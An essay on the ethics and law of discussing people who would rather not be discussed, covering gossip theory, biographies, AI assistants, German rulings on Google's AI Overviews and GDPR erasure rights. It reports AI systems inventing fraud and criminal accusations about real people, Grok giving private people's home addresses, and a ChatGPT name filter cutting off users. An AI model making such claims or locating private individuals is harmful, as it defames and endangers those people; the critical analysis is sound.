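The argument therefore gives the electrician a reason to object when people discuss his burglaries, and that reason gets stronger with time. If the burglaries are old and irrelevant to anything the listener has to decide, whoever mentions them has to justify doing so, as when someone brings them up at his daughter's wedding. The argument can't give him a veto, because a customer who asks about his past before handing him a house key needs the answer to decide whether to trust him.

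The woman who was abducted by a stranger when she was fifteen has an even stronger claim. She wants people to be able to meet her as something other than the girl in the case, and since she did nothing wrong, nobody needs to know about the abduction to protect themselves from her. People may have a serious interest in the crime, but it is mostly in what happened and how the police behaved.

### Gossip

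Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, thought there was no separate right to privacy. Her paper *The Right to Privacy* (1975) opens with the remark that nobody seems to have a very clear idea what the right is. According to *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood*, she then argued that nobody should have a very clear idea of it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's "simplifying hypothesis" is that every privacy right is part of some other right. If you look into my house with an X-ray device, you violate my rights over my property and my person. If you torture me to get information, you violate my right over my person. If you promise to keep my secret and then tell it, you break a promise. On her view, we can explain why each of these acts is wrong without appealing to a separate right to privacy.

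She tests this on gossip. *Thomson on privacy*, Michael Green's teaching notes at Pomona College, quotes the passage in full. In her example, some acquaintances trade very personal stories about you, which they learned without violating any of your rights, and none of them is breaking a confidence. Thomson can't find any other right that they violate. If they did violate one, her hypothesis would be in trouble, but she thinks people have no right against gossip.

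Lever replies that rights over property and the body are less clearly defined than Thomson's argument requires. Thomson holds that we have a right not to be looked at and waive it by going outdoors. But Lever, following the philosopher Stanley Benn, distinguishes a passerby's glance from watching and recording someone all afternoon. Thomson also says that if she and her husband argue beside an open window, people in the street may listen. Lever agrees that listening would only be bad manners, but adds that an open French window would not permit them to walk in and borrow Thomson's philosophy books. We decide what an open window permits partly by asking how much it matters to people to keep others out. If that is right, interests such as privacy help to explain the limits of property rights, and Thomson can't explain privacy simply by appealing to property rights.

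Thomson considers whether publishing personal facts might violate a right not to be caused distress, and answers that the public's right to a free press mostly overrides it. Green observes in further notes for Pomona College that this concerns a legal right, because the value of a free press has no bearing on a friend who spreads your secrets. He also can't see why she doesn't apply the point about distress to gossip, which can hurt a great deal.

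She seems right that nobody has a veto over gossip, though she doesn't give the reason that people can't run their own lives without discussing other people's. A woman who asks a friend what to do about her sister's drinking is gossiping about her sister. New employees often learn from gossip which manager to avoid being alone with, and that manager would veto such warnings if he could.

But people can have a legitimate complaint about gossip even if they have no right against it. Suppose a man overhears that a colleague has had a miscarriage and repeats it at lunch because it is news. He learned it innocently and promised nothing, so on Thomson's view he violates no right. Repeating it is still cruel, and he needed a far better reason than making conversation. Thomson's theory allows that a promise to keep it to himself would have given the colleague something close to a veto, though her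 wish alone would not.

### The people who want to talk, and the people who want to know

Volokh's argument against information privacy is about law. My right to control what you communicate about me, he writes, is "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me". He argues that governments generally shouldn't decide which subjects people may discuss. To make an exception for privacy, courts would need a broader principle, such as that speech deserves less protection when it injures someone's dignity or has no legitimate public interest. Other people would then use that principle to suppress much more speech. He therefore supports only restrictions that speakers have accepted by contract, including a doctor's or lawyer's implied promise of confidentiality.

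He is not very enthusiastic about the conclusion. He says privacy laws "just don't get my blood boiling", and he would quite like to be able to stop people from talking about him, even if it meant that he couldn't talk about them. But he worries about the precedent such laws would set.

Much of this legal argument doesn't apply to morals. A neighbor who decides to keep quiet sets no legal precedent, and Volokh lists social norms among the things that protect privacy well enough without speech restrictions. But the interest of people who want to know still applies. Volokh argues that speech about "daily life matters", such as whom to do business with or leave in charge of a child, matters at least as much as the art and product reviews that the law protects.

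One of Volokh's examples shows how the legal question differs from the moral one. A newspaper revealed that the student body president of a community college was transgender, and she sued. Volokh agrees with the court that this had no bearing on her fitness for office. But some voters think otherwise, and he argues that the state should not decide for them what is relevant. That argument is hard to rebut when applied to courts, but it is much less useful to an editor, who has to decide what to print. An editor who thinks the fact is irrelevant, and who expects some readers to hold it against the student, can't justify printing it by saying that readers should make up their own minds.

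Years later, Volokh faced such a case himself. A woman whose lawsuits he had written about asked him to stop and to take down what he had written, and then sued him. Some readers of his blog thought he had the right to keep writing about her but shouldn't. In *Writing About People Who Don't Want to Be Written About* he replies that a mere request doesn't create a moral duty to remove someone's name. An article without the parties' names is less credible and harder to find, because readers look up court cases by those names. If asking were enough, many more people would ask. If a writer made an exception for people who had received threats, some people would invent threats, including, he thinks, some who are otherwise decent.

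Although he denies the veto and the burden, he does weigh people's circumstances. He normally wouldn't name someone who says she was sexually assaulted, but he thought this case was different, partly because the woman had tried to publicize some of her own suits. He left her name out of the post while a judge was considering whether she could sue him under a pseudonym. He also accepts that the importance of the matter and the age of the post might sometimes change his mind. His reasons are strongest for lawsuits, which people conduct in public and under their own names, and don't obviously apply to a litigant's teenage son.

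### An unauthorized biography

Suppose a biographer is writing the life of a famous living conductor, who refuses to be interviewed and asks his friends to refuse too. Several musicians say that he bullied them for years. The biographer also has some love letters the conductor wrote in his thirties, a former girlfriend's account of an illness he had as a boy, and the name of a daughter who left home at 17 and has never spoken to the press.

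If people like the conductor could veto their biographies, the only biographies of living people would be ones their subjects liked. Readers would lose the most, but the musicians would lose something too, because the years of bullying are part of their lives and they want to describe them. The conductor's objection to that chapter has hardly any weight. The musicians saw how he behaved every working day, and he can't reasonably have expected that none of them would ever talk about it.

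The letters are like Salinger's. The biographer may describe the affair if the woman is willing to talk about it, but printing what he wrote to her needs a much better reason. Whether to include the illness depends on whether it explains anything. If it damaged his hearing, it belongs in a musician's biography. If the girlfriend knows about it only because he told her in confidence, and it left no trace in his work, the biographer should leave it out.

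The daughter has a better claim than her father does. The biographer can hardly write about the father's family without mentioning that he had a child who left, and the father is entitled to tell that part of his own life. But readers can understand it without knowing her present name or where she lives, so the biographer should have a definite purpose for printing either, even if she hasn't shown that the book would harm her.

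### A wish with no harm behind it

Now suppose Varnholt gives the neighbor no reason because she doesn't have one. The planning quarrel never harmed her, and she isn't ashamed of it. She would just rather people didn't talk about her.

In an essay in the magazine The Point, Pressly discusses a hacker who secretly watches someone. It seems clear that the hacker has wronged the person, but it is hard to say how the watching was bad for them. This suggests that someone can have a complaint without being harmed. But the hacker had to break in to see anything, while the neighbor was sitting in the hall, so the case doesn't show that it is wrong to repeat something learned fairly.

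Names make a better comparison. If a man called Robert dislikes being called Bob, decent people call him Robert, even though "Bob" does him no harm, and it would be rude to demand an explanation. So a bare wish does count for something, at least when honoring it requires no sacrifice. The neighbor may also have a bare wish, to tell a good story about an evening she remembers. The story is about Varnholt, but the evening and the conversation were the neighbor's too. It isn't obvious that either wish should win, though a considerate neighbor with plenty of other stories would probably tell one of those.

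A wish not to be discussed, with nothing else to support it, is therefore only a weak reason for silence. It can settle the matter when the speaker has little at stake, but it is outweighed when a memoirist wants to describe her life or a client needs to hire a consultant. Only Westin's argument would give the wish alone more weight, and it fails when the same facts concern more than one person. Nissenbaum's theory requires a norm that supports the wish, Marmor's requires a significant loss of reasonable control, and the argument from the chance to change requires a past that still gets in the person's way.

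In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone has a reason for not wanting to be discussed. A soil chemist who is hiding from someone might ask a colleague not to mention her to anyone and refuse to say why, because explaining would tell one more person that she is hiding, and from whom. Insisting on a reason would make her give up part of what she is trying to protect. A neighbor may get one such request in her life, and she can assume without much risk that there is a good reason for it. A publisher who gets thousands can't assume that every time, since people who want to bury a scandal can also decline to explain.

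## Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI system

Most of the moral arguments about gossip and privacy assume a speaker like the neighbor, who was in the hall the evening of the planning quarrel and tells the story to a few guests she knows. It isn't obvious that these arguments apply unchanged to an assistant, which wasn't there, doesn't know who is asking, and may tell the story to anyone who types Ilse Varnholt's name.

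### Friend, journalist, encyclopedia or search engine

A friend may talk about Varnholt partly because Varnholt is part of the friend's own life. That was much of the reason Salinger's wishes couldn't bind Maynard. An assistant has no life to describe and loses nothing by keeping quiet, so the case for answering has to rest on the user, or on other people who benefit when users can find such things out. A client about to hire Varnholt as a planning consultant needs the answer just as much whether it comes from a friend or an assistant. But when the user is only curious, Varnholt's bare wish for silence can be reason enough for an assistant not to answer, even if it wouldn't be for a friend.

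The developer has an interest in its assistant answering questions generally, since people pay for that, but it would sell just as many subscriptions if the assistant didn't discuss the planning quarrel.

Journalists often have no personal connection to the story either, but they do a lot of work before they publish. Before a newspaper reports that the transport minister is under investigation, somebody decides that the story is worth printing, a reporter probably calls her for comment, and an editor reads the draft. She can also see from the byline whom to complain to. Nobody does any of this when an assistant writes a paragraph about her. European law exempts journalism from some data protection duties, but a developer that wants similar freedom ought to do some of the same work. An assistant can rely on the newspaper's work if it repeats the report accurately and names the newspaper. If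 the assistant falsely adds that she faces charges, no reporting supports that claim.

An AI assistant writes about Varnholt whenever someone asks, in different words each time, and she will never see most of the versions. An encyclopedia, which an assistant sounds most like, has only one article on each subject. Its editors decide who gets an article, and they wouldn't choose Varnholt. If she had one, her nephew could spot a mistake and get it fixed for every reader.

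A search engine lists other people's pages, and readers can see who published them, for example that council minutes come from the council. Even so, the EU's highest court held in Google Spain (2014) that a search engine must sometimes remove links from the results for a person's name. Developers who prefer to compare AI systems to search engines would therefore still have to deal with requests from people who don't want to be discussed.

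### Many users, one speaker

If the neighbor gets the story wrong, any of the forty people who were in the hall can correct her, but an assistant makes its mistakes in private, to one user at a time. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, which found that they were correct 91% of the time. At Google's volume, that still means millions of wrong answers every hour. For 56% of the correct answers, the linked pages did not support the answer, so a reader who checked them often could not have told whether an answer was right. These figures are not specific to answers about people, and answers about obscure people are probably less accurate.

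Scale also makes silence more serious. A considerate neighbor can give in to a weak request to stop telling the story, because anyone who wants to hear it can ask someone else in town. If a developer grants Varnholt's request, the story disappears for every user of that assistant at once, including a local historian and the client who is about to hire Varnholt. The developer would be deciding for millions of people, most of whom would never know.

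### Putting scattered facts together

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for everything about a woman named Varnholt. The assistant finds a property notice with her address, a newsletter showing that she chairs the gardening club every Thursday evening, and a niece's wedding page that mentions she lives alone. Each page is harmless on its own, but a burglar could combine them to work out that her house is probably empty on Thursday evenings.

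Nissenbaum's answer about online court records also applies to the objection that all of this was already public. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) makes the same point against data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. An assistant saves its user even more effort than a broker does because it also matches records to a person, and it may attribute another woman's debts to Varnholt.

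Sometimes, however, people need the assembled picture. Voters benefit when a reporter puts scattered facts together by matching the minister's relatives against company registers. A profile of someone's private life seems objectionable when it answers no particular question. An assistant can tell a client what Varnholt knows about planning law without adding where she spends her Thursdays. If a user wants "everything" about a private person, the assistant could reasonably ask what the information is for.

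### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on whether an AI answer is more like a list of search results or a statement by the company that provides it (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26).

Two related publishing companies asked for an injunction against Google. In January someone had searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar text. Between them, the two overviews said the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never took place and changed names to avoid detection. The AI had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that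 didn't mention them.

Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes between those who cause a wrong directly and those who only contribute to it. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, had treated search engines as contributors, which had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. It reasoned that people can't make use of the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges held that AI Overviews are different, and that Google is directly responsible for them, on three grounds:

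- Google's AI wrote the overview in its own words and gave it its own structure. It answered the question with a "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do.
- Above all, the overview made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy. They couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the claims.

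The third ground seems to me the hardest to answer, because it doesn't depend on any theory about what an AI system is.

If the websites didn't make the false accusation, the company that built and offered the system must have. The argument from wording covers more cases, since an accurate summary is also in the AI's own words. The court applied it to claims that had some basis elsewhere. Google pointed to angry customer reviews, but the judges answered that Google had made the complaints its own by rewriting them, and that reviews by unknown users didn't prove the complaints true. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and it couldn't.

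Google also argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court compared users who read only the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

LG München I accepted that Google can in principle invoke the freedom to express opinions, but gave its claim little weight. The court reasoned that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it was nobody's conviction, that offering AI search is mainly a business activity, and that the opinion rested on false facts. This is a sensible view of Google's interest as a speaker. It does not account for readers' interests, but readers had nothing to lose in this case because a false warning about a publisher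 is of no use to anyone.

The judgment is much less useful to people who want silence about something true. The court repeated the German rule that people must generally put up with true statements, even harmful ones. So its reasoning would help the minister with the false statement about charges but not with mentions of the investigation. The EU's data protection law did not apply because it protects only human beings and the plaintiffs were companies.

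The injunction is preliminary. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal, and there seems to be no appeal decision yet.

### Where other courts have gone

A court in Aachen soon applied the Munich reasoning to a case about a person. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. In August 2026 a colleague told him that Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in full paragraphs, wrongly attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. It also ignored or rejected a lawyer's letter, and on September 24 the court ordered it to stop making the claim. The judges remarked that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI and would have learned that the statements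 were false.

Vetrugno argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts are converging on this view, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. But a Berlin court ruled the other way four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheap imitations of its brands. The judges thought that a reasonably attentive user sees such answers as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own. They also found that Google doesn't steer what the answers contain.

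The two judgments are partly compatible. The Berlin court applied trademark law, so it had to decide whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The imitations in that case were on the linked websites, whereas the accusation in the Munich case did not appear on any website. But the courts disagree about what ordinary users believe when they read an AI answer, and neither judgment cites any study of users.

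Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that holding companies responsible for every output would encourage them to suppress too much. OpenAI's list of blocked names suggests that this is a danger, since blocking a name is an easy way to avoid a lawsuit. The Munich court left room for a milder rule, under which a company has to check an answer against its sources only after someone complains. That rule would have helped the publishers and the doctor without requiring Google to stop discussing them.

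An American court was more forgiving when Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely described it as a complaint against Walters for fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI before trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the summary as fact. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), Walters also hadn't shown that the journalist believed it.

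Cason had further reasons. She credited OpenAI for its efforts to reduce mistakes and its warnings to users, the ABA Journal reports. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He had suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court refused to make a developer automatically liable for its model's hallucinations.

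That refusal seems right, but a general warning is a poor defense once someone has reported a specific error. Walters lost partly because the one known reader was a skeptical journalist. A landlord who asks about an applicant may be less careful, and the applicant gains nothing from a warning that only the landlord sees.

### Users as speakers and as listeners

Some people would say that an AI assistant is an instrument, like a word processor, and that the user is the speaker. The user's question largely determines the output, while the developer doesn't choose the words and often can't predict them.

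In some uses, the user is the speaker. If a daughter describes her father's violence and an assistant turns her notes into a chapter, the chapter is hers, and the father is objecting to her memoir. But if a user asks who Varnholt is and the assistant's answer includes an accusation, the user is not the author of that accusation, because they are reading it for the first time. Who supplied the facts therefore matters more than who typed the prompt.

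A better argument starts from listeners. People can have an interest in learning something even if nobody has an interest in telling them, and American law recognizes a right to receive information as well as a right to speak. Character Technologies relied on this right in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had heavily used Character.AI, its service for talking to invented characters. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words produced by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before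 an appeals court could consider the question.

Garcia wasn't about statements about third parties, and the ruling was provisional. Still, the argument from listeners seems the best reason to let assistants discuss people who would rather they didn't. It doesn't require an assistant to have opinions or a life of its own. It also has sensible limits, because its strength depends on what the listener would learn. Voters have a strong interest in knowing about the minister's investigation, but none in a false report that she faces charges. A stranger has very little interest in knowing the abducted woman's present name.

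### Talking about someone in the user's own life

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her partner reads her messages and has twice grabbed her by the throat. She asks whether she is overreacting and how she could leave safely. Her partner has written to the developer asking that the assistant never discuss him.

When a woman describes a partner who is hurting her, his wish not to be discussed should count for very little. She is describing her own life, and since she supplied the facts, the assistant reveals nothing about him that she didn't know. Nissenbaum's test supports this, because people expect someone in trouble to describe whoever is causing it to a friend, a doctor or a helpline. If his wish could end the conversation, he would decide whether she gets help. The comparison with a friend works well here, since a friend who refused to listen because he had asked not to be discussed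 would be failing her.

A name filter would make this mistake automatically. In 2024, ChatGPT's filter ended the chat when an answer was about to include a listed name, so a woman whose partner was on the list could have lost the conversation.

An AI assistant hears only one side, but it can be fair to absent people without refusing to discuss them. It can take a user's account of danger seriously and help her plan without claiming to know everything that happened between her and the other person. If a man complains that his sister is "a narcissist", the assistant can help him prepare for a difficult dinner without agreeing with the diagnosis.

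The partner has a better complaint about what happens to the information afterwards. Suppose she mentions that he takes medication for depression. If the assistant stores this and later includes it in an email to her employer, or the developer trains a model on the chat and the detail appears in an answer to someone else, it has gone far beyond her purpose in sharing it. Preventing that would not disadvantage her. The partner also has more at stake if she asks for help with a public post that names him. It is still her story, but strangers will read it, and the assistant should help her separate what she saw from what she suspects.

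### Looking people up

So far the woman has supplied every fact. If she asks whether her partner has a record of violence, the assistant has to look for information she doesn't have, and it could find the wrong man, as Google's AI did with the doctor. She has an excellent reason to ask, so it should search, tell her which reports it found and say how sure it is that they concern him. It should also warn her that finding nothing doesn't mean he is safe. It has no reason to mention his debts or his mother's address.

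Finding out where someone is requires much more caution. Sherman describes a test in which the technology site Futurism gave Grok, xAI's assistant, the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four more. A name followed by "address" could be enough of a prompt, and at least some of the addresses came from data brokers.

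In January 2026 Sherman asked four other assistants (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) for "someone's home address", and all of them declined. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear, and listed ten data brokers when he asked for them. He didn't name anyone, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done with a real target, and newer models have since come out. But it does show that a refusal achieves little if the assistant then explains how to find the address elsewhere.

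The main reason for caution is that an assistant can't tell who is asking. "My partner has left and I need to know where they are" might come from a worried spouse or from the man the soil chemist is hiding from. If he gets her address by lying, he may kill her, whereas lying to get advice about leaving a violent relationship would do her no harm. An honest user usually loses less from a refusal, because the police can check on a missing person and a process server can deliver court papers without the assistant giving out an address.

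He could still use a search engine, as Sherman acknowledges, but he may not know how to connect a conference program, a new surname and a photograph of a street. An assistant could do that for him in seconds. It should decline both to work out her address and to repeat one it has found. It can still discuss her research with anyone who asks, even though her papers name her university.

Someone in hiding shouldn't have to ask not to be located, because asking could reveal that she is hiding. A rule against locating private people covers her without her telling anyone.

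## Legal rights to erasure, objection and correction

People in the EU who don't want an AI assistant to discuss them have some legal recourse. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, they can demand that an organization correct the information it holds about them, stop using it or delete it, though each demand has conditions. People in the United States usually have no such right if the information is true.

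### What the law covers

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ilse Varnholt's council term and her part in the planning quarrel qualify, even though they are public. A description that omits her name also qualifies if people can identify her from it. So does a false statement about her, since the right to correct inaccurate data would otherwise never apply.

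The law doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so Varnholt can't use it against the neighbor who tells the story at dinner, or against her nephew when he pastes the family's emails into an AI system. But a company that provides the means for such personal uses isn't exempt, so the developer has duties even when the user is only curious.

One of these duties is to have a legal basis for using the data. A developer can hardly get consent from everyone who appears on the web, so it will usually rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6. To do so, it must have a genuine and lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override that interest. Article 5 requires the developer to be able to demonstrate all of this and to take every reasonable step to keep the data accurate.

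Sensitive information has stricter rules. Article 9 of the GDPR bans most uses of data about health, religion, sex life or political opinions, with exceptions such as facts the person has plainly made public. Article 10 allows the use of data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards. Read literally, Article 10 would stop an assistant from discussing most criminal trials, and the EU's highest court has had to relax it for search engines.

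### Correction, objection and erasure

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed. If prosecutors dropped the case against the transport minister, for example, an answer that mentioned only the investigation would be true but incomplete. Article 18 lets a person demand that a developer stop using a disputed fact while the developer checks it. A politician could abuse this by disputing a true report just before an election, but the developer may keep using the report if an important public interest requires it.

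A person who accepts that a statement is true can still object under Article 21 of the GDPR, on grounds relating to their "particular situation". The developer must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override theirs, so the objection shifts the burden of justification to the developer. The GDPR gives people an unconditional right to object only to direct marketing. Varnholt's bare wish wouldn't be enough, since she has to point to something about her own situation. The soil chemist has an excellent ground, but to use it she would have to tell the developer that she is hiding.

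Erasure, under Article 17, is narrower than its other name, the right to be forgotten, suggests. The person needs one of several listed grounds. The likeliest are that the developer no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that it has no overriding reason to reject the person's objection, or that it used the data unlawfully. Even then, Article 17(3) makes exceptions where the developer needs the data for:

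- freedom of expression and information
- a legal duty or an official task
- public health
- archives in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them
- legal claims

Developers will mostly rely on freedom of expression and information. This includes the freedom to receive information, so a developer can invoke its users' interest in an answer. But the data must be necessary for that purpose. Voters' need to know about the minister's investigation doesn't justify keeping her medical history.

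| Step | The person must show | The developer must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a request | Who they are, if there is reasonable doubt | That the request is clearly unfounded or excessive, if it refuses on that ground |
| Correction | That the statement is wrong or incomplete | That it took reasonable steps to be accurate |
| Objection | A reason from their own situation | Compelling grounds that override that reason |
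| Erasure | One of the listed grounds | That it needs the data for an excepted purpose |
| Finding the person's data | Extra details, if the developer needs them | That it can't identify the person, if it refuses on that ground |

The developer normally has a month to respond, and if it refuses it must explain why. The person can then complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

The last row could become a loophole. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) quotes guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, that developers generally can't yet identify a particular person within a model. A developer might cite this guidance to refuse almost any request, and the paper warns against reading it so broadly. The guidance is a much better reason for not finding Varnholt in a model's parameters than for not correcting the model's answers about her, which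 anyone can check by typing her name.

### Whether a developer can claim to be a journalist

Newspapers don't have to grant all these requests. Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and lets them exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary work from much of the GDPR. Each country sets its own exemptions in national law, and they vary a good deal.

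The EU court reads "journalism" broadly. In Satamedia (2008), it considered a Finnish company that offered tax data by text message. A customer sent a person's name and town, paid about two euros, and got back that person's income and assets. The court said this could be journalism if its sole purpose was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, regardless of the medium or whether the company made a profit. It left the decision to the Finnish courts, which held that the mass release of tax data went beyond journalism. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that result in 2017.

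An assistant that takes a name and returns a paragraph seems closer to the text-message service than to a newspaper, because it answers one customer at a time and nobody has decided that the facts are worth publishing. The EU court has also said that a search engine's work doesn't appear to be journalism, even when it links to journalism. Writing isn't what exempts newspapers, or a company that wrote credit reports in full sentences would be exempt too. So a developer couldn't claim the exemption just because its assistant writes text while a search engine only lists it.

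A reporter who uses an assistant to research a minister's relatives has a good claim to the journalism exemption for that work. The developer can't use that claim to cover every other user, but it doesn't need to, because even a developer that isn't a journalist can rely on freedom of information when it weighs an objection or a request for erasure.

### How the court weighs requests to search engines

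*The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models* (Mo, 2024) traces the right to a 1995 EU directive, but the right attracted wide attention only with the Google Spain case in 2014. Mario Costeja González had found that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 announcing the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The debts had long been settled. The Spanish authority let the newspaper keep the notices, since the law had required their publication, but told Google to remove the links.

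The EU court ruled that Google could be required to delist a page even if the page was lawful. Searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. The court held that, as a rule, the person's rights override both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through a search for that name. The public's interest can outweigh those rights if, for example, the person has a role in public life. The person doesn't have to show that the link harms them.

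That rule favors the person asking more than most of the moral arguments do. It is tolerable partly because delisting removes so little. The notices stayed online, and someone researching the property auctions of 1998 could still find them.

In GC and Others (2019), four people had asked Google to delist pages containing sensitive data about them, including reports of a criminal investigation that ended without a trial and of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. The court held that the bans on processing such data, now in Articles 9 and 10 of the GDPR, apply to search engines, but only once someone asks for a link to be removed, since a search engine can't check the whole web in advance. Google then has to decide whether the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

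For old criminal proceedings, the court listed the factors to consider: how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how much time has passed, the person's public role and past conduct, the public's interest today, the publication's content and form, and how the link affects the person. The court added that even if Google keeps the links, once someone asks, it must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about the outcome first.

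TU and RE v Google (2022) was a dispute about accuracy. Two people who ran investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticized their investment model. They said the articles contained false claims. The website that published the articles had been accused of blackmailing companies with bad publicity. Google said it couldn't tell who was right.

The court held that a person who asks Google to delist a page must show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and don't have to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google must delist the page if the evidence is good enough. Otherwise, it may keep the link and doesn't have to investigate, but it must add a warning if it learns that a court or authority is considering whether the page is accurate.

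### When there is an answer instead of a link

An assistant has no link to delist, but its developer can copy the effect of delisting. The assistant could leave out the auction when someone asks about Costeja González and still mention it when someone asks about debt collection in 1998.

Delisting under Google Spain applies to searches for a person's name, so it wouldn't help the abducted woman, who worries about users who already know of the crime and ask who the girl was. Articles 17 and 21 aren't limited to searches by name, so she could object to the answer directly. A developer would then need a compelling reason to give her name to someone who didn't already have it.

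The rule on accuracy needs more adjustment. It makes sense to ask TU and RE for evidence against an article, because the article has an author with sources and Google only linked to it. If an assistant accurately summarizes the same article and cites it, a similar rule seems fair. But if the assistant made up the accusation, there is no article to rebut, and the person would have to prove that something never happened. The Munich court saw a similar difficulty with AI Overviews. Under a better reading of the GDPR, the person would only have to identify the false statement, and the developer would then have to name its source or stop making the claim.

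Developers can't satisfy the accuracy principle just by warning users that AI makes mistakes. A ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took this view in 2024, though it thought such warnings help users. Its report was preliminary, but the reasoning seems sound.

The duty from GC and Others would be easier to apply to an assistant. Google can only move a page about an acquittal to the top of a list, whereas an assistant can put the acquittal in its first sentence, or write "prosecutors have not charged her" next to any mention of the minister's investigation. A European court would probably require that note, but it is unlikely to bar the assistant from discussing the investigation, because the minister holds office and the investigation concerns how she uses it.

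It is less clear whether assistants would also be allowed, as search engines are, to ignore sensitive data until someone complains. A developer can't check in advance every page its assistant might fetch, but it can train the assistant not to volunteer a private person's illness or old conviction, so it has less excuse than a search engine to wait for a complaint.

### Whether the model itself contains personal data

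So far it hasn't mattered whether a trained model contains anything about Varnholt, because the answer about her is personal data either way. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. A model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and learns how they relate. On this view, the resulting numbers contain no information about any individual, even if the system can produce a sentence about that person. People could therefore exercise their rights over the assistant's input and output, but not over the model. Training the model unlawfully wouldn't by itself make it unlawful to use.

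The EDPB rejected such a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. In the passage Grasshoff and colleagues quote, the board says personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to produce it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The developer has to document this, and regulators decide case by case.

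Staufer's experiment gives some support to the EDPB, because the model did better on well-known people, which is hard to explain unless it learned something about them in particular during training. Hamburg could answer that a tendency isn't a record. That may be an accurate description, but the GDPR defines personal data as information relating to a person, and this definition doesn't depend on how a computer encodes the information.

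The dispute matters less to most people who object to an answer, since both sides agree that the output is covered. It matters more to those who want the developer to change the model and not just hide its output, as noyb does in its complaint about the invented murders. It also matters when a developer gives its model away. If the model contains personal data, Article 19 requires the developer to tell recipients about a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that companies build new models from old ones and often don't know anybody more than one step along the chain. A person could therefore win against the first developer and still find the same claim in the product of another company that hadn't heard of the case.

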